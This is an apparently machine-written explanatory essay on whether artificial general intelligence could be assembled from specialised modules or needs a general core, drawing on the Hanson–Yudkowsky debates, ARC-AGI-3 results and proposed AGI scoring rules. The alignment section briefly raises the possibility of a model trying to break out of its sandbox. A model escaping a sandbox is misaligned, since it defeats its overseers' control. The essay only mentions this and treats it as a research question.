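# Building artificial general intelligence from domain-specific modules, and what that would mean for alignment

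## What counts as a module, and what counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. On one view, engineers could build such a system piecemeal, starting with a part that does one thing well and adding others until few human tasks remain outside its reach. The parts might be programs for playing chess, recognising faces or predicting the structure of proteins. Sceptics reply that adding parts will never produce AGI, or will produce it only if a single general ability accounts for the system's success. The dispute matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A system of separate parts might be easier to inspect and correct than a single undivided system, but parts that are harmless on their own might also do harm together.

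The idea is much older than current AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small agents, none of them intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder does little more than switch on other agents that find a block, grasp it and put it down. In the same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a design for robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Engineers could add a layer that overrode the ones below without having to rebuild them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, applied the idea to plans for a general AI. The contents list of *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which he posted to a mailing list, has an entry for domain modules,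 or "domdules", followed by one for a world-model that integrates them. Much of the later disagreement is about this integration.

### Modules

A module is a part of a system that does a limited job and that people can describe, test or replace largely apart from the rest. The spelling checker in a word processor is a module because a programmer can test it on a list of words, or swap it for a better one, without disrupting the rest of the program. A chatbot's politeness is not a module, because nobody can separate it from the rest of the chatbot. Most real cases lie between these two, which is why the definition includes the word "largely".

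The parts of a mind can specialise in two ways, and people arguing about modular AI tend to go wrong when they confuse them. A domain-specific module specialises in a subject matter, such as chess or faces. A functional subsystem specialises in a mental job, such as memory or planning, across subject matters. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, used the heart to explain the difference. The heart supplies the body with oxygen, which people need to run down prey, but it isn't specialised for running down prey. Losing all knowledge of chess only stops a person from playing chess, whereas a person without a heart is, in Yudkowsky's words, "a system that ceases to function". Yudkowsky thought intelligence had many functional subsystems that all depended on one another.

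Anyone who hopes to build AGI by adding parts can add domain-specific modules in any order, and each is useful as soon as it is added. A functional subsystem, by contrast, may be useless until the rest of the system is in place, and then improve performance on every subject at once.

Some parts are hard to classify. A region of the human cortex appears to specialise in faces, so it seems to be defined by its subject matter. But Yudkowsky pointed to evidence that when brain damage impairs face recognition, it causes other deficits too, which suggests that the region serves the learning of very fine visual distinctions in general. If so, it is a functional subsystem used most often for faces.

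Engineers set the boundaries of some modules in advance, though the parts may still interfere with one another in use. Other modules form during training, when the adjustment of a network's connections leaves some groups of units doing a distinct job, and somebody then has to find the boundaries. A common measure from graph theory scores a proposed division of the network into groups by counting the connections inside the groups and subtracting the number expected from random wiring. The groups in the highest-scoring division are the candidate modules. This measure is rough, partly because two strong connections can cancel each other out, so dense wiring between two groups does not prove that much information passes between them.

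In current systems a module can take at least five forms:

- a region of a network, meaning a group of units inside one trained model;
- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train and attach to an existing model while leaving the original weights alone;
- a separate model with its own training, such as a protein-structure predictor, which another program calls when it needs one;
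- a software tool, such as a calculator, a search engine or a database;
- an agent, which is a model set up to work on a task over many steps, usually with tools and some memory of its own.

Unlike the other kinds of module, an agent with a limited job on a team may contain a language model that could have done any of the other jobs too. A system can therefore be modular even if its parts are not narrow. It also needs an integrator to decide which modules work on a problem and combine their results. The integrator may be a simple routing rule or a very capable model.

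A system can make its own modules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model Astra played unfamiliar puzzle games in September 2026 with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for the combat rules, one for the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what had happened. The first three programs are highly domain-specific modules, but Astra was already a general model when it wrote them, so they can't be the source of its generality. Finding specialised modules in a capable system is therefore not enough to show how it became capable.

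### Two meanings of generality

In September 2026, NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined the term. There is also no generally accepted test for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to people defining it differently.

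Breadth is distinct from level of ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that AGI arrived with language models several years ago. On this usage, a system can be general even if it is mediocre. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow.

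Breadth can mean coverage, the range of tasks a system can do now, or the ability to learn tasks it cannot yet do. The computer scientist François Chollet argued for the second meaning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what its makers built in and how much experience it used. If engineers wrote a separate program for each of a thousand games and combined them into one system, it would have a great deal of skill but almost no intelligence on Chollet's definition, because the engineers did all the learning.

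Whether AGI by addition is even coherent depends largely on which of these meanings we choose. Each new module raises coverage directly, but it helps with learning only if there is transfer, meaning that what the system gained in one domain improves it in another. A very large collection of modules might cover nearly every job that existed last year and still be unable to do one invented next year. Adding a module that makes new modules could remove that limit, but such a module would look a lot like the general ability that the collection was supposed to do without.

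ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests inspired by Chollet's definition, defines AGI in terms of learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. In the spring of 2026 the leading models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives their scores as 0.43% and 0.18%. By September Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's own software, where it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

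This is strong evidence of learning, but its scope is limited. ARC Prize itself does not call Astra AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. Efficiency here also refers only to the actions taken once a game has begun. It leaves out what the model absorbed in training, which Chollet's definition would count. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly complains in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet first.

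The difference between the two set-ups also bears on what counts as a module. In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, the surrounding software also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to "high" in both, the score was 54.8% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one. The adapted set-up changed memory, a functional subsystem that lay partly outside the model, and added no knowledge of the games.

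That raises the question of whose ability a test measures. The AGI Society faced the same difficulty with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and that Astra then formalised and checked it. A joint achievement of several systems is not automatically an achievement of any one of them. Anyone judging how general a modular system is therefore has to define what the system includes first.

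### Why the scoring rule matters

Measuring generality as coverage also requires a way to combine the scores. Suppose a system has ten abilities, six scoring 100 out of 100 and four scoring 1. The arithmetic mean is about 60. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is about 16. The two means reflect different assumptions about whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. For subject matter it often does, since a chemist can be good at chemistry without knowing any music. That assumption is much less safe for functional subsystems, as the heart example suggests.

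*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to put a number on AGI, defines it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The total score is an ordinary average, with each ability counting for a tenth. The last column below is this report's addition, and it sorts the abilities by the distinction between subject matter and internal function.

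| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | subject matter |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | subject matter |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | subject matter |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | function |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | function |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | function |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | function |
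| Speed | 3 | 3 | function |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | sense |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | sense |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for subject matter and 18 of the 50 for internal functions, so most of what it lacked was internal functions rather than knowledge of another subject. The sorting is debatable, since reading is arguably a function, but a few changes to it would not alter the pattern.

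Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile of scores as well as the total, because a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They also warn of workarounds that give an illusion of generality, such as feeding a model an enormous text each time it is used because it cannot retain anything from the last time. As a real remedy, they suggest adding a module, an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in.

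Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, went further and changed the rule. Fourati's starting point is the generalised mean of the scores s₁ to s₁₀, which has an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower the exponent, the less a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. Fourati's coherence score is the average value of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with ordinary averages of 27 and 58 in Fourati's paper. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 57 for GPT-5.

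The general argument is persuasive, but the exact figures deserve less trust. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes any geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using one trillionth would be equally arbitrary and would give about 4. The scores also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5's 60% for hearing combines full marks for speech recognition with zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to those subskills, the 60% drops to nearly zero. A strict rule and a fine enough division could make almost any system, and perhaps many people, look incoherent.

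Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its memory storage score, which rises from 0 to 30. This raises the ordinary average by three points and the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. So a project that adds modules one at a time will seem to make steady progress by the ordinary average, but hardly any by the geometric mean until somebody supplies the missing function.

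No comparable figures exist for the models of late 2026. In August of that year, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati applied the coherence score to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 67%, but that score isn't comparable with the earlier ones because the tests are different.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for comparing definitions of AGI, makes the more basic point that the ten-ability scale measures breadth across domains but does not require a system to cope with novel conditions. That is mostly fair. The memory storage section does test whether a system retains new information, and the on-the-spot reasoning section includes a task in which the system must infer an unstated rule from feedback. But that task is worth only one point out of a hundred, so GPT-5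 lost only one point by scoring zero on it.

### Alignment

A system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Alignment is separate from ability, since a system can pursue the right goal and fail, or succeed at something nobody wanted. A system can also behave well in every observed run without being aligned. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox. That is reassuring about those runs, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act with other tools and more at stake.

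The definition applies only to things that pursue a goal, such as agents. A calculator can be correct or faulty, but not aligned or misaligned. It can still make sense to ask whether a system is aligned when each of its modules is more like a calculator, since a planner, a memory and a set of tools may together pursue a goal that none of them pursues alone.

The clause about unforeseen situations is the hardest to meet, and how hard depends on which kind of generality a system has. If a system is general only because it covers a fixed list of tasks, testers could in principle check them all, though combinations of tasks would soon make the list very long. A system that is general because it learns will acquire skills after testing ends that no one had thought to list.

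## The view that general intelligence is a large collection of specialised parts

The simplest argument for building AGI by combining specialised modules is that minds may already work that way. On this view, people can do so many things because each person has a large collection of specialised skills and knowledge, with no single ability underlying them all. An engineer who wanted a machine with the same range would have no shortcut to supplying all those parts.

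### Hanson's case

The economist Robin Hanson reached this view largely by asking how innovation works. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) sums up his side of a debate about whether the first team to set off an explosion of machine intelligence would quickly control a large part of the world. He thought the answer depended on how many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking (the general design of a mind, as opposed to what it knows about particular topics) remain undiscovered. One sufficiently powerful insight might let a single AI learn faster than everybody else put together. Hanson gave five reasons for thinking such insights are rare.

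Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer, and they usually need many small supporting ones. Intelligence has an extremely wide scope because it covers basically all mental tasks. Hanson therefore expected it to improve through small contributions from many builders and users. This is probably his best reason, because the evidence comes from many industries. It is only a base rate, though, so it makes a single decisive insight unlikely without being evidence about minds in particular.

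Hanson also argued from prehistory that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but made their ability to do so grow faster. The same was true of farming and industry. He argued that all three changes helped innovations to spread, so any early improvement in the brain's design must mainly have helped people pass on what they had learned. On this account, a modern engineer can do more than a chimpanzee largely because the engineer has inherited a huge number of small discoveries from other people. Yudkowsky instead took human dominance over chimpanzees as a sign of better brain design.

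The remaining three reasons come from the history of AI. Older researchers told Hanson's generation that new architectural ideas are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Doug Lenat concluded from his early learning program, Eurisko, that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply more computing power to old methods, or when a team became better at combining many small contributions, as IBM's did with the quiz-show program Watson.

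Lenat's experience is weaker support than it looks. His next system, CYC, contained a lot of knowledge but, as Hanson admitted, still didn't learn fast. Hanson suggested that it might need more knowledge, or a different kind. He may be right, but any failure could be explained in one of those two ways, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the idea.

Hanson concluded that future superintelligences would owe their breadth mainly to vast mental content and computing resources. Large language models fit half of this prediction very well, since they were trained on more text than any person could read and use enormous amounts of computing. But they acquired this content through one training process, and nobody built their parts separately. The five reasons don't really bear on that difference. A mind could have an unremarkable architecture, enormous knowledge and no separable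 parts, so an argument against a master insight does not by itself support the case for modules.

In an interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson also argued that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are "not fully general", and that a brain uses many of them for each task. He reasoned by analogy with schools, jobs, companies and nations, where a few general tools are each worth a lot, but the specific ones are so numerous that together they account for most of the value. He saw the same pattern in academic citations, where the most famous papers receive only a small part of the total, even in mathematics. If intelligence has 100,000 pieces rather than ten big ones, no single discovery matters very much. Hanson suspected that people prefer the ten-piece picture because they think of intelligence as whatever made the mathematician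 John von Neumann so much better than everyone else.

This argument depends on how we assign the value. Most of what a lawyer knows is specific to the law, and the lawyer learned nearly all of it by reading. We could credit the value to thousands of separate pieces of legal knowledge or to the one general skill the lawyer used to learn them. Hanson's view requires the first choice, but he gave no rule for choosing between them.

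He told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. He also thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then, such as the leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, has been much faster than that forecast suggests, which counts heavily against it. This progress counts less clearly against his view that intelligence is a collection of many specialised parts, because a jump in a score can come from one big improvement or from hundreds of small ones in the same model.

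### Why a single method might not be enough

Even if somebody found a very good general method, there are arguments that specialised methods would still beat it in their own domains. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, gave one from evolutionary psychology, a field he helped to found. Brains are tiny compared with the world, so evolution favoured programs that discard almost all the available information and keep the little that matters for one kind of problem. A program for avoiding contagion has to track what has touched what, which is useless for catching a ball. Tooby's "iron law" is that whatever makes a program intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concluded that there can be no master algorithm, and that intelligence grows by bundling many "idiot savants" with different blind spots, which shrinks the range of problems none of them can handle but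 never eliminates it.

Tooby offered the law in a short essay, without measurements. The "no free lunch" theorems are a related mathematical result, and a small example shows their basic idea. Suppose each of three boxes contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. A learner opens two boxes and has to guess the third. Two arrangements always remain possible, one with a 0 in the last box and one with a 1. Averaged over all eight arrangements, every rule for guessing is therefore right half the time. The theorems extend this result to search and learning in general. No method beats another when we average over all possible problems, so a method can do well only by assuming something about the problems it will meet, and it does badly wherever that assumption is false.

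One reply is that real-world problems share regularities that a random draw from all possible problems would lack: things fall, causes come before effects, and nearby places tend to resemble each other. A method that assumes a few such regularities might do well on almost all the problems people care about. How widely it would work depends on how much structure different domains share, and the theorems provide no way to measure that. They rule out a method that is best at every possible problem, but AGI only has to cover roughly what people can do.

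### The ensemble and compact hypotheses

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2022) turned the disagreement into two hypotheses with different predictions. Both are about optimisers, which are procedures that search for good results, such as winning moves or accurate forecasts. Under the compact hypothesis, some optimisers work efficiently across real-world domains without being made of narrower ones. Under the ensemble hypothesis, general optimisers that aren't made of narrower ones either don't exist or are hopelessly inefficient, so a generally intelligent system works by choosing or creating narrow optimisers for each problem and combining their results.

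Suppose developers improve a system's forecasts in one domain. If the compact hypothesis is true, they have improved the method the system uses everywhere, so its forecasts in other domains should get better too. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, they have probably improved one part, and its forecasts in other domains stay roughly the same.

An invented example shows how much this matters for returns. Suppose there are 100 equally important domains, and in each one the first unit of effort brings a gain of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. In a compact world, each unit improves all 100 domains at once, so five units bring a total gain of about 194. In an ensemble world, each unit improves only one domain, so five units bring a total gain of at most 5, with one unit in each of five domains. Reaching 194 would take 500 units.

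DragonGod inferred that progress in an ensemble world would be much slower, and that strongly superhuman intelligence might never be worth its cost. One commenter asked why an AI couldn't learn all the domains, especially if many copies could work in parallel. In the numerical example it could, since the ceiling is just under 200 in both worlds, but the ensemble system needs 100 times as much effort to get equally close to it. Whether that is prohibitive depends on the price of a unit of effort, which may be falling. DragonGod also warned that the steeply diminishing returns came from a special case, in which people profit from a forecast by something like betting on it, as an insurance company does. In a winner-takes-most competition, a slight improvement in accuracy can be worth a great deal.

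DragonGod thought evidence from the human brain supported the ensemble hypothesis. Damage to one region can leave adults unable to tell faces apart although they still recognise objects, and a very rare condition impairs object recognition but not face recognition. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. DragonGod argued that a fully general recogniser would not narrow like this. Yet in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. The brain therefore contains specialised parts, but a flexible learning process may have produced many of them, and someone who thinks general intelligence is compact could accept that.

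Another commenter objected that there are three kinds of system: one that applies a single process to everything, one with a fixed set of special-purpose processes, and one that makes new special-purpose processes when it encounters a new kind of task. DragonGod answered that "ensemble" had meant the third kind. DragonGod had never considered a fixed set a serious candidate for general intelligence, because there are too many possible kinds of problem.

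This is a large concession, because a system that makes its own specialists can get better at making them, which helps in every domain it has yet to learn. DragonGod replied that such a system would learn new domains faster without becoming more accurate in those it already knew, which is still less than the compact hypothesis predicts. The distinction is fair, but Chollet defines intelligence as this ability to learn new things faster. The most defensible form of the ensemble hypothesis therefore already includes a general ability.

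### Two proposals from 2026

A more recent form of the view denies that people are generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls human generality an illusion. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is a co-author. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen plays much worse than programs that are no longer particularly hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. On this account, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

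Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this argument in December 2025. They said that it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is surely true, but it matters less for AGI, which requires only the range that people have. Carlsen being weaker at chess than a computer does not show that separate specialists could cover that range.

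Their case for specialisation is stronger. A system with limited resources can usually do better at one task if it spends nothing on unrelated ones. Training a network on several tasks at once sometimes helps when the tasks share structure, but it can also cause negative transfer, in which the tasks compete for the network's internal resources and performance suffers. AlphaFold predicted protein structures so well partly because its makers designed and trained it only for that. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either. They add that this is compatible with the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein predictor, but the predictor still benefits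 from working only on proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow one exception, for a general system that develops specialised parts internally. Some large networks already do something similar by sending each input through only a few of their many groups of weights. The exception is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to test, because if one large model equalled AlphaFold, they could say that it must have specialised internally.

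Their goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", not a fixed collection of experts. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any human task and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all. They measure success by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They think this requires generic knowledge, which the system could get by finding structure in unlabelled data, and a model of the world in which it can try out plans. Where a problem calls for several specialists, they want engineers to design the coordination. Only this last proposal is about assembling modules. Generic knowledge that speeds up learning everywhere is close to what their opponents mean by a general core.

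In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) propose something much more like AGI by addition. They want to replace giant general models with "societies" of small language models, each superhuman in one domain. Each expert would learn from an explicit map of its subject, such as a knowledge graph, which records facts as links between things, such as a drug and the protein it inhibits. Saving energy is a large part of the motive. Only the experts needed for a question would have to run, and many of them could fit on a phone.

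An orchestrator would split up each question, send the pieces to suitable experts and combine their answers, and a further stage would check the result. A question about diabetic kidney disease might go to experts on diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. The order matters, because the drug expert may need information about how well the kidneys work before it can assess whether a medicine is safe. If somebody later trained an expert on a rare disease, they could add it to the society without changing the other experts. Belova and colleagues expect such a society to approach the breadth of AGI asymptotically as its library of experts grows. They argue that if it beat human experts in every domain, there would be little practical need for a single general model.

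Supporters of this view have good evidence that small specialist models can be very capable. One team used a medical knowledge graph to generate more than 24,000 reasoning tasks and trained a medium-sized model on them. The model outperformed larger general models on 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. A smaller model trained on problems that link one, two or three facts also solved problems that link four or five. On the hardest problems, it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading general models at the time.

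These results concern single experts within medicine, but the breadth is supposed to come from the society of experts, and the evidence for that is thinner. Belova and colleagues cite MasRouter, a system that assigns work to models of suitable size, which improved performance by between 1.8% and 8.2% while using less computing. This is a useful gain, but it falls far short of showing that a system can cover new domains by adding experts.

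They name integration and coordination as the key risks of their approach. They write that a loose ensemble of experts does not automatically produce reliable collective intelligence, because the experts may make inconsistent assumptions, duplicate one another's work or have disagreements they cannot settle. When a new expert arrives, the orchestrator "only needs to learn" when to use it, which pieces of a problem to send to it and how to combine its answers with the others. That is a lot to learn, and they describe the orchestrator as general-purpose, so their society has one general part from the beginning, even if that part is small.

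### How many parts would be enough

Neither of these proposals comes with an estimate of how many experts a general system would need. The following illustration uses invented figures to give a rough idea. Suppose there are a million distinct tasks, and that demand for them falls off as one over rank. People then ask for the second most common task half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose also that each module does exactly one task, and that engineers build modules for the most common tasks first. With k modules and N tasks, the share of all requests that the system can handle is

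(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For a million tasks, the sum on the bottom is about 14.4. The most common task alone therefore accounts for about 7% of requests.

| Single-task modules | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 750 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 237,000 | 90% |
| 866,000 | 99% |

After the first few modules, each tenfold increase in their number adds about 16 percentage points of coverage. The project would look very promising at first, since 750 modules cover half of what people ask for. Covering 90% takes more than 300 times as many. The last few points are the hardest to gain, because each remaining task is so rare that hardly anyone would pay for a module to do it.

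The result depends heavily on how demand is assumed to be distributed across tasks. If demand fell off as one over the square of a task's rank, six modules would cover 90% of it. But the most common task would then account for about 61% of all requests, whereas Hanson thought that most of the value lay in a long tail of specific tools. That long tail is his strongest reason for expecting many parts. If he was right, a collection of single-task modules would have to be enormous before it was close to general, which is a reason to expect it to take a very long time to build.

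Defenders of modularity can reject the assumption that each task needs its own module. A carpenter uses the same saw, drill and plane to make bookcases, tables and doors, and can take on a new kind of furniture without buying more tools. Hanson expressed a version of this idea in his interview with AI Impacts, where he said that the brain uses many modules on each task. Each module would then do a narrow piece of work that many tasks require, such as comparing two quantities or keeping track of an object that has gone out of sight. Many of these modules would be functional subsystems.

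Combinations change the arithmetic completely. Fifty tools taken four at a time give

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 230,300

different sets, nearly as many as the 237,000 single-task modules that covered 90% of requests. With 72 tools there are more than a million sets of four, one for every task in the example. If the order in which the system uses the tools matters as well, each set can be used in 24 ways. A modest number of parts could in principle support a huge range of abilities, and adding one more tool creates thousands of new combinations at once.

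This is the best defence of the view, and it makes a purely modular AGI much more plausible. But the figure is only an upper limit on what the tools could do. Many of the 230,300 sets will be useless, as four kinds of hammer are for cutting glass, and some tasks will need a tool that isn't in the box.

The reply also doesn't explain how a system would know, as a carpenter does, which four tools a job needs. A system that tried a different set every minute would need about 160 days to go through them all, for a single task. Tooby recognised this problem in living minds. He wrote that the architecture has to identify, for every program and every combination of programs, the problems on which using it does more good than harm. He had experienced a conflict between programs himself halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to get to safety. In animals,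 natural selection dealt with such conflicts by testing whole bundles of programs together over many generations. A newly assembled collection has no such history, so some part of the system has to choose the combination, and the number of tools available doesn't explain how it would do so.

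## The view that general intelligence comes from one core ability

People who take this view think that a general core, a single ability or learning process, comes first and produces specialised skills in many domains. They think this core lets a person learn law, chess or carpentry. If some part of a system has to choose the right tools for every job, most of the intelligence may be in that part. On this view, a team that cannot build a general core could go on adding modules for ever without reaching AGI.

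Yudkowsky defends something close to this view, although in 2002 he rejected the idea that intelligence has a single essence. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011), the transcript of a June 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, he guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more deep insights into intelligence, certainly more than one but nowhere near a thousand. When Hanson pressed him, he said that one or two insights might be enough for a single AI to overtake everyone else.

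### Yudkowsky's six reasons and Hanson's answers

*Debating Yudkowsky* lists six reasons that Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful insights of this kind, each with Hanson's answer.

The first is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number, the common factor behind IQ, summarises much of the difference between people. Hanson answered that such correlations can arise without a single mechanism. People who are clever in one way may have children with people who are clever in another, skill at one task may help with others, or brains may differ in an overall chemical resource. He saw little reason to believe that people with a high IQ have a piece of architecture that others lack.

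Even if minds were purely modular, people's test scores would have a common factor if the tests shared modules. Suppose that each mind has 100 modules, that their quality varies independently from person to person, and that each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share 25 modules on average, half of those that each test uses, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5, and a statistician would find a strong common factor across the tests.

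Yudkowsky's second reason was that human reasoning fails in many specific ways. He mentioned the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards, such as 4, 7, A and K, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side has a vowel on the other. The answer is 4 and K, but most people get it wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain is badly designed and that a better design could do far more. Hanson replied that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear how much these biases hurt people in ordinary choices. He added that cheaper computing would make future minds more reliable without any new architecture. The failings are also odd evidence for a single core, because each one might need a separate repair.

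The comparison with chimpanzees is a much better argument. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans and chimpanzees diverged only about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much complicated new machinery. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, some of them larger in humans. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot compete with one person. Evolution would hardly have had time to make thousands of new specialised parts for human abilities, so a small change must have improved thinking about nearly everything.

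Hanson replied that, in prehistory, the change mainly helped people pass on what they had learned. Chimpanzees have some culture too, he added, but culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it. He argued that language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Chimpanzees could not copy people well enough to share in the gains, he argued, so people displaced them without needing a much better brain.

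Both explanations therefore start with a small change with very broad effects. Hanson's version also requires a brain that can learn almost anything another person can explain, which is most of what people want from a general core. His answer is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's hope of finding more insights of the same size, since one lucky change is little reason to expect several more.

Fourth, Yudkowsky asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. An ape called Kanzi picked up human skills by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but he never did research. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't connect you to 90% of the person. Hanson replied that people with a low IQ can't do the most demanding jobs either, and nobody has shown that they lack a special architecture. He said chimpanzees are clever enough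 for plenty of simpler jobs but, like most animals, won't take orders. Their refusal to take orders explains the absence of chimpanzee lab assistants better than the absence of chimpanzee discoveries, which Yudkowsky had asked about.

The fifth reason was the invention of science. Chemists and biologists could both use experiments, which were part of what Yudkowsky called a "core trick", and specialised skills followed quickly once people had it. Hanson replied that a scientific community needs enough people and enough communication between them, and that earlier attempts had probably been too small. He is right that nobody's brain changed when science began, so the example is weak evidence about architecture. But it does show that learned content can be extremely general. A module could therefore be general too, and one that taught a system to run good experiments might be worth more than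 thousands of modules for particular subjects.

Yudkowsky's last reason was that researchers trying to build AGI concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson answered that these researchers were a small group, that the vast majority of AI researchers collected small insights, and that academia discourages large projects that could combine a lot of content. Yudkowsky's reason is the weakest of the six, because what researchers choose to work on is poor evidence about how minds work.

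In the debate, Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the human genome. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he estimated that at least 90% of it is junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. The million single-task modules in the earlier illustration would then have 75 bytes each, roughly enough for a dozen English words, so people cannot have been born with a module for every task. But 75 megabytes has room for several hundred fairly elaborate modules, so the argument is much weaker against the view that the mind combines a moderate number of tools.

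### Physics without a physics module

People can do theoretical physics, chemistry and programming, even though none of these existed while the human brain was evolving and so natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at them. Defenders of a general core infer that these abilities are by-products of something evolution selected for other reasons. They expect an AI that matches a good human chemist to match a good engineer at about the same time, because both need the same underlying ability. Yudkowsky made a similar prediction in the written exchange that preceded the debate. He thought a machine could beat people at chess by inhuman methods, but that one that did biological research like a person would need a whole mind, which could learn many other jobs too.

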